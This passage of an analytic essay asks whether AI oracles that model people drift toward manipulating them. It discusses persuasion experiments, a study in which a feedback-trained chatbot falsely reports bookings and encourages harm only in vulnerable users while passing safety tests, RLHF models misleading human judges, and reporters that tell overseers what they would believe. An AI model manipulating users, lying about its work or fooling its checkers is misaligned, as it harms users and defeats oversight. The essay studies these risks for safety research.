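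Yudkowsky's public reply in 2012 dealt partly with the reporting step. Deep Blue, the chess computer, could tell someone to move a pawn, but its reason would be a search through billions of move sequences that no one could follow. An oracle might likewise propose a DNA sequence for a cancer drug that biologists couldn't check. People would soon insist on understandable explanations, and the designers would have to turn "understandable" into a procedure. In Yudkowsky's version, the system models the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the world after each possible explanation, and selects an explanation on that basis. It would then use a response model to choose answers for their effect on the reader, even if the intended effect was a true belief.

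He illustrated how this could go wrong with an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that there is no cure, that the patient will die soon and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It gives this answer because it predicts that the patient will read it and commit suicide. The disease is then gone at no cost, and the forecast has come true because the patient believed it. Nobody gave the system a hostile aim, but it chose the answer for an effect that the patient didn't know about and would not have wanted.

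Yudkowsky used the example to illustrate the danger of rewarding accurate explanations without regard to the result. He thought rewarding good results was also dangerous, since the system might tell users something false because acting on it would turn out well. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain. The example depends on the system knowing too little about what people want. It forecast the patient's reaction correctly but scored the result by the words of the request, which didn't mention staying alive. If it had been better at inferring goals, it would have rejected that reply. So a designer who removed knowledge of what people want but left knowledge of how they react would make an oracle more dangerous.

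Karnofsky's defenders objected that Yudkowsky had described only some tools. Google Maps, for example, does not score a route higher because the driver will like the look of it. The discussion under Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) made the distinction more precise. Suppose engineers ask for a bridge design. The system could rank plans by how sturdy each bridge would be if built, which would put an unattractive plan for an excellent bridge first. Or it could rank them by how sturdy a bridge would result from showing the engineers each plan. The second ranking rewards plans that the engineers will accept, which gives the system an incentive to make its plans appealing. A commenter pointed out that this dependence on human reactions has one advantage, since a proposal to kill everyone would score badly if the operators were sure to refuse it.

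The objection holds for Google Maps because its designers knew how drivers read maps and settled on a display format before anyone asked for a route. Armstrong doubted that this would work for the plans a superintelligent tool might produce, which would be more like instructions to fund one laboratory and email a certain politician. People's understanding of such a plan would depend almost entirely on the summary. If a good summary were defined as one that people in the future would agree was good, a plan to kill everyone might pass, depending on how the designers defined agreement. Letting people choose the best of several summaries wouldn't solve the problem, since they wouldn't know what was being summarised. Armstrong concluded that a superintelligent tool would be only slightly safer than an agent. A commenter replied that Karnofsky probably had in mind something less powerful, whose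 reasoning people could inspect.

The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how many useful answers fit a format that designers can set in advance. A train time and a ranking of alloys by melting point both do. A plan for reducing poverty in a particular city probably doesn't, because someone or something has to decide which of its many consequences the mayor needs to hear about.

### Closeness in design space

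Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that human modelling is "very close" to manipulation in design space is about engineering mistakes. They picture all the possible versions of a system arranged by similarity, with worse bugs putting a version further from the intended design. Builders might end up with any of the nearby versions, so all of them should be safe. As a toy example, they imagine a system whose objective has the wrong sign, so that it minimises what its builders wanted it to maximise. They would much rather see that error in a system built for something abstract, like solving puzzles, than in one whose objective involves what people want.

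In the station example, a helpful answerer whose objective has its sign reversed picks the reply worth least to the traveller. If it can't lie, it says "Yes", which is worth 0.2. If it can, it might say that no trains are running to Leeds, which is worth nothing. A literal answerer with the same fault gives the wrong answer to the question, "No", which is worth 0.8. The size of that gap depends partly on the example, but the reason for it is more general, since a faulty system that knows what people want can aim at the opposite.

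Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model would help a faulty system work out which mistakes its overseers might make and how they would respond to different behaviour, which would make it easier for the system to hide what it was doing. They also say that if a system cares about people's values and has an accurate record of them, outsiders who want to influence the system can threaten the things it values.

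They say these reasons for caution are not decisive. Being close in design space doesn't make an error likely, because most bugs would make the station answerer talk nonsense, and its owners would soon notice. The dangerous bugs leave the forecasts working and change only the objective. A company can make that change on purpose, and training can produce something like it without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems trained on human approval probably have an incentive to win it by any available means, including manipulation. A traveller who heard "Yes" and never learned about the 9:30 may rate the reply as highly as one who heard the full answer. Such incentives seem a more likely source of trouble than a misplaced minus sign.

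### Goal inference without a response model

Karnofsky's 2011 design is a possible compromise, since it infers what the user wants but reports the result in a standard way. An oracle built this way might keep much of its usefulness without making the forecasts that manipulation depends on.

At the station the compromise works well. The designers could require the reply to include the most relevant fact for every goal with a probability above one in ten. Goals A and B both qualify, so the traveller hears that the 9:15 goes to Leeds and that the 9:30 gets there sooner. This reply is worth 0.98. The system doesn't predict what the traveller will do next, so the railway can't tell it to maximise boardings. The railway would have to rewrite the rule to leave out other trains, and anyone who read the new rule could see what it had done.

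This doesn't remove response models altogether. The designers still assume that readers will understand and believe a plainly stated fact, which is a minimal prediction about readers that is the same for everybody. A single rule for everyone also performs worse in several kinds of cases.

Clark's restaurateurs who accepted only one card named it, so that a true answer wouldn't mislead callers. An oracle that can't foresee how a questioner will take its answer can't offer that protection. A nervous flyer who asks whether there have been any crashes this year may get a complete and accurate list, and cancel a safe trip. An oracle that foresaw this could add how many flights had landed safely. But a dishonest oracle could use the same foresight to choose the list for its effect. Removing that foresight prevents deliberate misleading but leaves the accidental kind.

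Explanations would also get worse, since the system couldn't predict that a table of stress measurements would baffle the mayor. It could offer several versions and let the reader choose, though that would mean more reading. Designers could also write different formats for engineers and mayors, but they would then be supplying the missing response model by hand and would have to anticipate every kind of reader.

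The oracle would also be wrong about things that its answers change. Suppose 300 people plan to take the 9:15, which has 200 seats, and each asks the oracle whether it will be crowded. Going by previous weeks, it says yes. If 150 of them then switch to the 9:30, the 9:15 leaves with 50 empty seats and the forecast was false. An accurate answer would have to account for how people react to it. Carroll and colleagues describe designs that make a system ignore its incentive to influence people, for instance by having it plan with an inaccurate model in which its outputs don't affect certain parts of a person. Such designs would produce the same kind of mistake. If the oracle does model people's reactions, it again has a choice, because some questions have more than one answer that would come true once people heard it. Saying that a bank will fail may start a run on it, while saying that it is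 sound may prevent one. If both forecasts would come true, the oracle decides whether the bank fails by choosing between them.

A system that doesn't forecast people's reactions still has most of the knowledge it would need to do so. Goal inference already involves predicting which question someone with a given goal will ask. To predict what the same person will do after an answer, the system only needs to work out what they will then believe, which a capable system could probably do if its objective rewarded it. The Arbital article on behaviourist genies describes the hope that a model of the programmers' intentions could be too coarse for psychological manipulation. But in the station example, any model good enough to produce the helpful reply is also good enough to pick the manipulative one. However, the manipulation there only gains the railway one more passenger, on a train the traveller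 was already considering. Getting people to do something they strongly oppose would presumably take much more knowledge.

Some manipulation may not need a response model. Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeatedly retraining and adjusting a recommender could push it towards whatever makes the company most money in the long run, even if it was built only to optimise short-term measures. The railway could do something similar by trying ten ways of answering questions about Leeds and keeping the one that filled the most seats on the 9:15. The system would end up with the bare "Yes" because that reply had worked on earlier travellers, even though it contained no prediction about any of them.

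## Evidence on whether manipulation needs a detailed model of its target

If trial and error like the railway's works well in general, designers overestimate both the protection gained by keeping an oracle ignorant of its questioners and the danger of letting it work out what a questioner wants. Since 2024 several research teams have measured how much AI systems can change people's minds, and some varied what the system knew about each person.

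Most of these experiments measure persuasion, which isn't quite the same as manipulation. Researchers tell a system which position to argue for and record how far the participant's opinion moves, but they don't establish whether the participant would have objected to the system's methods. The results show what abilities a manipulator could use, which is enough to test much of premise 3.

### Adding personal information

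In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a working paper, researchers in Lausanne had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. People whose GPT-4 opponent had access to their personal information had 81.7% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human. For example, if half of those debating a human had moved closer, nearly 65% of those debating GPT-4 with personal information would have done so. Without the personal information, GPT-4 still did better than the human debaters, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.31).

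This is weaker evidence that knowing the individual matters than it looks, because both figures compare GPT-4 with people. Measuring the effect of the personal information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. One result can be significant and the other not even when the true difference between them is small.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made that comparison directly and with far more people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and most of them then discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a set position. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. When participants rated the statement again, the average conversation had moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group that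 had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers personalised the arguments in three ways. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included such information, and used such information to choose between possible replies. The second and third methods also used nine other details, including age, party and trust in AI. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the total effect, and no method added more than one point. Other changes to the system had much larger effects.

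| Change to the system | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same program (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

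The researchers also tried instructions that depend on understanding the target. One was to draw out the person's views before arguing, and another was to fit the argument to the audience's moral values. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts did best, and across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

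Hackenburg and colleagues trained a response model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's belief, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a much larger commercial model. Giving the response model information about the particular person added little, so the gain came almost entirely from what it had learned about people in general. Using it also led the open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so the response model was probably also picking better claims or better wording.

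On these figures, a generic argument persuades nearly as well as a tailored one. An oracle that knew people in general but nothing about its questioner would keep about 95% of its persuasive power. Learning which alloy an engineer needed, and why, would add very little to its power to persuade that engineer of something else.

There are three reasons not to rely on the 95% figure. The models without personal information still read everything the participant typed, so the experiments measured what a file on someone adds to a conversation with them. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, and some of that gain may have come from the model responding to what the person said, though a conversation also leaves room for more claims. The files were also thin, and contained nothing like the fact that someone wants the job in Aberdeen in order to leave a marriage. The newest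 models tested were from the first half of 2025, and later ones may make better use of the same details.

### Volume of claims

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against people with a record of persuading others. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned performance bonuses. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

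The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then held the AI to human length and speed and compared it with 43 of the debaters, who had since practised for eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The AI and the debaters did equally well. The limits had cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. Averages over so few groups tend to show a stronger correlation than individual conversations would, but the experiment limiting the AI's length also suggests that making more claims is more persuasive.

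Knowing the listener doesn't seem to have helped the human persuaders much either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. The comparison depends on the persuaders' own descriptions, and the study varied who did the persuading and how fast they wrote, but not what they knew about the participant. The study is therefore weaker evidence about personalisation than the 2025 experiments, though it covers newer models.

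The paper also extends these results from opinions to money. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a fundraiser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI. The AI's only instruction, the same for every participant, was to explain what a donation achieves.

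A designer who withholds knowledge of individuals from an oracle could compensate by allowing longer answers, which can cover several possible goals. But longer answers also contain more claims, and these results suggest that such an oracle might be more persuasive than one that knew the questioner and replied briefly. Short answers aren't safe either, since the AI limited to answers of human length still moved opinion by nearly 10 points.

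A rule against lying might not make a manipulative system much less persuasive. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants were almost unable to tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, and it became no more persuasive.

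When researchers followed up with participants in the 2026 opinion studies after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading doesn't help someone who has already acted on a changed opinion in a way they can't reverse, but slow campaigns to shift beliefs would presumably need repeated conversations. The study leaves open whether repetition makes the effects last, which matters for an oracle that people consult every day.

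### Reasoning about what the target thinks

Political persuasion may need a model of the listener less than most persuasion does, because one more argument for a policy rarely hurts. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a game that players can lose by saying too much. They wanted to test theory of mind, the ability to explain and predict behaviour from what someone believes and wants, and in particular the ability to use it to change what someone does.

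In the game, called MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as public trust in AI and the speed of its development, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target is missing four. The target starts out favouring one of the other two proposals and would switch to the third if it learned everything. It picks the persuader's proposal only if it hears two particular facts without the ones that undermine the case for it. The persuader can't lie, so it has to win by choosing what to leave out, much as the railway did.

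Two of the nine facts win the game, two lose it and five make no difference. A persuader who states n facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both losing facts. The bracketed term is the chance of including both winning facts, given that neither losing fact is included. A persuader who presents two random facts wins 2.5% of the time. The chance of winning peaks at 7.5% with six facts and then falls, because each additional fact could be a losing one, so a persuader can't win this game reliably just by making more claims.

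In the 2025 study, the target was a simple program that always chose the best proposal given the information it had. It answered questions about its information and preferences truthfully but never volunteered anything. When the persuaders had to ask for these details, 124 people won 29% of their games. The researchers report that OpenAI's o1-preview did 11 points worse, which was not significantly above the 10% they had set as chance. When the researchers showed persuaders the target's information and preferences, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%.

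In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with a later OpenAI model, o3, and then used people as targets instead of the program. In one experiment, the targets played a role, and the researchers paid them to follow assigned preferences. In another, the targets followed their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

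| Target | o3, target's mind hidden | o3, mind revealed | People, mind hidden | People, mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

o3 almost never persuaded the program unless the researchers supplied the target's beliefs and wishes. It persuaded people about half the time without this information, and it rarely tried to get it. In the role-playing games where the target's beliefs and wishes were hidden, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or preferences 0.4 times per game and stated 4.4 facts, compared with 1.9 for human persuaders. The researchers calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games, so people must have responded to something other than the two decisive facts.

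Some of what human targets responded to was harmless. They volunteered what they cared about, so o3 didn't have to ask, and in some games a proposal suited both sides better than the target's first choice. Human targets almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of the role-playing games they chose better. Many of o3's successes in those games were therefore not manipulation as defined here, since the targets would have had little to complain about. In the games about people's own views, o3 may also have changed what the targets valued. In one conversation, it apparently argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

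So a system can win people over without working out what they think, as the political experiments also suggest. But the right-hand side of the o3 results supports premise 3, since the same system became much more effective against the program once it had a description of the target. The evidence with people is weaker. The improvement from 51% to 66% could be chance. The improvement from 43% to 94% is based on 23 and 18 games, after the researchers discarded well over half of the trials, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the preferences in the survey. That improvement was no longer statistically significant when they relaxed this rule.

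The difference from the political experiments probably comes from the task. Someone who persuades by adding arguments has little use for a description of the listener, but someone who persuades by leaving things out has to know which facts would matter to that listener. Answering questions is often closer to the second case. An oracle asked about the job in Aberdeen can't mention everything, and to steer the questioner toward accepting, it would need to know whether to leave out the schools or the weather.

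MindGames also suggests that the hard part for these models was finding out what the target wanted, since they used the information well once they had it. Moore and colleagues caution that o3 may have failed for other reasons, such as weak planning over several steps or trouble with a partner as uncooperative as the program. But if finding out was the obstacle, questioners remove it by explaining their situation, as they should to get a useful answer. Denying the oracle stored information about its users will not prevent this, because the question itself contains the information.

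### Learning to single out the susceptible

In all of these experiments the researchers told the system to persuade. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether manipulation would appear without such an instruction. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on user ratings, like the thumbs-up or thumbs-down people can give a chatbot's reply. Other language models played the users.

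At first all the simulated users gave ratings that a system could exploit. Some talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist and approved when it encouraged a harmful wish, such as using drugs. Others asked it to book a ticket and couldn't see that the booking tool always failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful wishes and saying that the bookings had gone through.

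The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable, with backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' backgrounds suggested independence, and these users approved of sound advice. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In a further check, the same thing happened even when the backgrounds did not describe the exploitable users as gullible.

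A simplified scoring scheme shows why recognising individuals matters here. Suppose a harmful reply scores +1 with an exploitable user and −1 with anyone else, and a proper reply scores the reverse. A chatbot that gave everyone the same reply would score 0.96 by replying properly and −0.96 by replying harmfully, so training would push it towards proper replies. A chatbot that could tell the groups apart would score 1 by harming only the exploitable 2%, so its whole incentive to do harm, worth 0.04, would depend on that ability.

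This supports premise 3 more strongly than any of the persuasion results do. Personal information added almost nothing to the average effect of an argument in the 2025 political experiments, but it could still have had a large effect on a few of the 77,000 participants. Companies also use paid raters in training, and Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

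Singling people out also made the behaviour harder to find. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than before training, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, any difference disappeared. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, even as three-quarters of it, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the test scores.

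Another remedy was to have a language model veto harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the veto stopped the chatbot from lying that it had booked a ticket, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Such a question is accurate, relevant and hard to object to, so an overseer would have trouble distinguishing it from the helpful remark about the 9:30.

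The study involved no real users, and the researchers designed both the exploitable users and their ratings. They acknowledge that some of the set-up is unrealistic, and that real therapy users might more often reward difficult truths. But their argument needs only a small minority of real people to resemble the exploitable users, which seems likely enough. They also cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on approval could lead models to mislead real human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That work supports the general mechanism, but not the finding about the 2%.

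The chatbot also needed fairly little information about each person. It learned to identify a kind of person from cues in the text, without building up a history of anyone. An oracle that answered single questions and kept no records would have fewer cues, but a message such as "you're the only one I can talk to" would be enough.

### Steering with no model of anyone

Llama-3 had already gained general knowledge of people from human writing before Williams and colleagues trained it. The systems in an older experiment lacked even that knowledge. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that improve their scores by changing what they are supposed to predict. Their main example is a program that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can improve its predictions, or it can change its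 users to make them easier to predict, perhaps by driving away those with varied tastes.

They reduced this to a test using a program too simple to represent a person. At each step, the program guesses two numbers, A and B. It receives no inputs and consists of little more than the two guesses, which training adjusts. Both numbers vary randomly around zero, so the best honest guess for each is zero. But whenever the guess for B is above 0.5, A stops varying at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable.

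Guessing 0.5 for B adds 0.25 to the average squared error on B, but it removes all the error on A at the next step, which equals A's variance. If A's variance exceeds 0.25, a program has less error over time when it deliberately guesses B wrong. B is like a recommendation, and A is like a user whose behaviour the recommendation simplifies.

Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts the program to reduce its current error, and a guess of 0.5 increases that error. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that runs many copies of a program side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies their training settings. Copies whose guess for B drifts above 0.5 have an easier task and score better, so the method tends to copy them. With this addition, the programs often learned to guess B wrong.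 The researchers had not changed how the programs were scored, and no copy predicted the effects of its guesses.

The same thing happened in a simulation of news recommendation, where systems that went through population-based training changed their users' interests earlier, faster and further. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would affect interests, so it is not evidence of how easily real readers change. But it does show that selecting among systems by their scores can increase whatever influence they already have.

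A company that runs several versions of an oracle and keeps the one whose users come back most often is doing by hand what population-based training does automatically. The same is true of a company that keeps the version whose forecasts of its users' behaviour come true most often, since a version that sends every traveller to the same train makes their behaviour easier to forecast. The oracle doesn't need a model of humans in either case, because the information about what works on people is in the record of which versions the company kept.

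This kind of steering has limits that a model of humans would remove. It takes many rounds of trial and feedback, and it finds only what works on the people and questions the system has already encountered. For example, learning to fill the 9:15 doesn't teach a system to sell season tickets. Without cues about individuals, the system also can't confine its worst behaviour to the few people who reward it. Denying an oracle models of humans would therefore still block sudden or well-aimed manipulation that trial and error could not produce.

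To block the rest, designers would have to control the feedback. Krueger and colleagues found that training a system to consider only its immediate score can fail to do this. In another of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move, and cooperating raises its score only later. A program trained to consider only its immediate score should never cooperate, yet some training methods produced programs that did. They also tried moving each copy of the program to a different environment at every step, so that it never benefited from changes it had caused. This worked in both of the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

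## Checking answers from a system that models its checkers

Even when the feedback is controlled, somebody still has to judge the answers. An engineer can test an alloy in a furnace, but a city can't try out a fifty-year transport plan before adopting it, so people have to judge the plan by reading it. According to premise 4, their judgement is less reliable when the answerer could manipulate them, even if nobody meant it to.

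### The independent audit

*Thoughts on Human Models* contains the main argument for premise 4. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its builders are fairly confident that it is safe. They run it in isolation on data from a made-up city, then on stranger made-up data to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and measurements in their favour. The builders must decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

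Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how well human approval indicates a good design depends largely on whether the AI models people. If an AI designing a transit system knows about tunnels and timetables but nothing about its judges, a design that impresses them is probably good, since the AI had no other way to impress them. If it works from a model of human approval, its designs will be shaped partly by what makes good transit and partly by what wins approval. The judges can't separate the two, because their own approval is the only test they have. The danger is greatest if a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this AI to a student who revises only from past exam papers, so that a high mark is weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

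An example with invented figures shows how much less reliable the judges' approval could become. Suppose the AI can produce 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good. The judges approve 90 of the good designs and mistakenly approve 45 of the 900 bad ones (5%), so an approved design is good with probability 90/135, or 0.67. If the AI knows its judges well enough to make 60% of the bad designs look good to them, they approve 540 bad designs along with the same 90 good ones, and the probability falls to 90/630, or 0.14.

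| Invented case | Good designs approved | Bad designs approved | Chance that an approved design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ignorant of its judges | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.67 |
| AI that knows its judges | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 0.14 |
| Same AI, with a second test it could not prepare for | 81 of 100 | 27 of 900 | 0.75 |

The last row adds a test that passes 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones, whatever the AI knows about people. A second panel of similar judges would help much less, because what fooled the first panel would probably fool the second. Mechanical proof checking is attractive because knowing about people doesn't help the AI get an invalid proof accepted.

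Knowledge of people should also help the AI design better transit, because passengers are people. But if judges approve 60% of bad designs, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to about 57% to bring the probability that an approved design is good back to 0.67.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that no audit of this kind can be fully independent. The judges check whether a design gives people what they want, so an AI whose designs pass must already have some information about what people want. He is right about transit, because nobody could plan it well without knowing that passengers dislike changing trains. But the 60% in the example comes from knowledge of which mistakes the judges miss. An AI could have that knowledge without knowledge of what passengers like, or the reverse, although a capable AI that had learned from human writing would probably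 have both.

### Training, rebuilding and bugs

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an AI with no model of people could still end up fooling its judges. Suppose it proposes a station in a lake, the judges reject the design, and the engineers alter the AI and try again. The engineers repair the faults that judges notice and leave the others, so the remaining faults are increasingly ones that judges miss. If each attempt were instead a fresh draw from the same 1,000 designs, the rejections would do no harm, and the first design to pass would still be good with probability 0.67.

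They call this "outer-loop" pressure, because it acts through people who rebuild the system between versions. They consider it weaker than "in-loop" pressure, which arises when the system itself optimises for what its model of people would approve. A team might rebuild a system a few dozen times, while in-loop pressure acts far more often. However, Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, an automated outer loop, and it produced steering even in programs with no model of people. The outer loop is probably weak for a city that commissions one transit system, and stronger for a company that tests new versions on its users every week.

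An unreliable audit matters more if the system is faulty. A bug can make a system use its knowledge of people to harm them, as the reversed sign in the station example showed. Suppose a bug makes the transit AI minimise complaints instead of journey times. If the AI can't predict complaints, it would produce nonsense, but if it can, it might cut services in districts where people seldom complain. That design could pass the audit because few people would object to it.

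Shah was not persuaded that such errors are likely to be catastrophic. He could find only one scenario in which they would be, where builders give a powerful optimiser a fixed mathematical goal that they can never correct, and he did not expect anyone to build AI that way. For systems that people continue to adjust, his objection weakens the argument that such errors would be catastrophic but doesn't remove it, since people correct only the errors they notice.

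### What training on approval does to human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model for human approval affects real judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually by using an automatic predictor of their approval. The researchers used it on two small language models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. People in a pilot had checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the predictor rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

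People then judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts. They approved more of the outputs produced after the training, but the outputs' correctness barely changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
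|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these set-ups, 58.5% of the judges' verdicts were wrong after the training, which is worse than random guessing. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the programs had become harder to read, so the judges relied more on their tests, and incorrect programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognise as wrong.

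These judges began with much higher error rates than the 5% in the transit example, and their error rates rose by less than its jump to 60%. Both versions had learned from human writing, so the experiment varied what the training rewarded but not what the models knew about people. It therefore supports the point about in-loop pressure but does not show how much easier an ignorant system would be to check. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the trained models misled people far less often, but this works only where somebody can measure correctness, as with programs that have a full set of tests. Wen and colleagues also note that they studied only two tasks and asked only for verdicts of right or wrong, and that more detailed feedback might work better.

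### Telling legitimate modelling from manipulation

When Garrabrant and Shah discussed human models in February 2021, Garrabrant said his main reason for avoiding them had changed. He still thought modelling people was close to manipulating them, but by "close" he now mainly meant that an observer inspecting the system could not tell which it was doing. He thought twenty years of hard work might enable people to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that modelled people to manipulate them from one that did so legitimately. He therefore argued for systems that do only physics, since the only boundary an observer could enforce would exclude all thinking about people, including the harmless kind.

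In the station example, the helpful answerer and the railway's answerer differ only in what they maximise, so an inspector who found a forecast of the traveller's reaction inside either system could not tell from it which system it was. Omissions are just as ambiguous. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that shares a person's goals but may still withhold information for that person's benefit. Such an assistant might leave the stress tables out of a mayor's report because they would confuse him, while a dishonest one might leave them out to hide a crack, and the mayor would receive the same report either way.

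Shah agreed that systems are harder to oversee when their work is close to manipulation, though he was much more optimistic about oversight in general. He thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether its feedback comes from humans. A system trained with human feedback to design transistors will learn mostly about transistors, while one that sells things will learn about customers however it is trained.

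Garrabrant replied that the training methods Shah favoured ask people to judge a system's reasoning as well as its results. A furnace test can show whether an alloy survives 900 degrees, but only a person can judge whether the argument for choosing it was sound, and a system trained on such judgements will learn something about how people think. Shah agreed. He guessed, using numbers he admitted were made up, that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% in a marketing system.

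Shah still wanted people to give feedback on how the system reasons, because a system trained only on results may reach the right answers by a process that nobody has examined, and it may behave unpredictably when conditions change. Garrabrant agreed that this risk was real and different in kind from manipulation. Keeping a system ignorant of people therefore sacrifices some safety as well as usefulness, because it rules out that feedback. Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore both approaches because neither satisfied him. Shah thought his own was far more likely to succeed and would not have put resources into the other. Much of their disagreement depends on how well people will be able to inspect the inside of AI systems, which neither claimed to know.

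### Answering as a person would believe

An oracle can also fail its checkers by telling them what they would have concluded anyway. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast footage, and the AI carries out the sequence whose footage they rate highest. Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage still looks fine. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the swap or the tampering internally. The goal is to add a second part, the reporter, which uses this information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

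The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, in which people can tell what happened, but two very different reporters would do well on these. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault. The "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would believe. The two differ when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, because the simulator still reports that the diamond is safe.

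When the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training that rewards agreement with their labels favours the simulator. Suppose they label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. The simulator reproduces the mistakes and agrees with every label, while the direct translator disagrees with 20. If the labels are perfect, the two reporters score the same, so the data still doesn't favour the honest direct translator.

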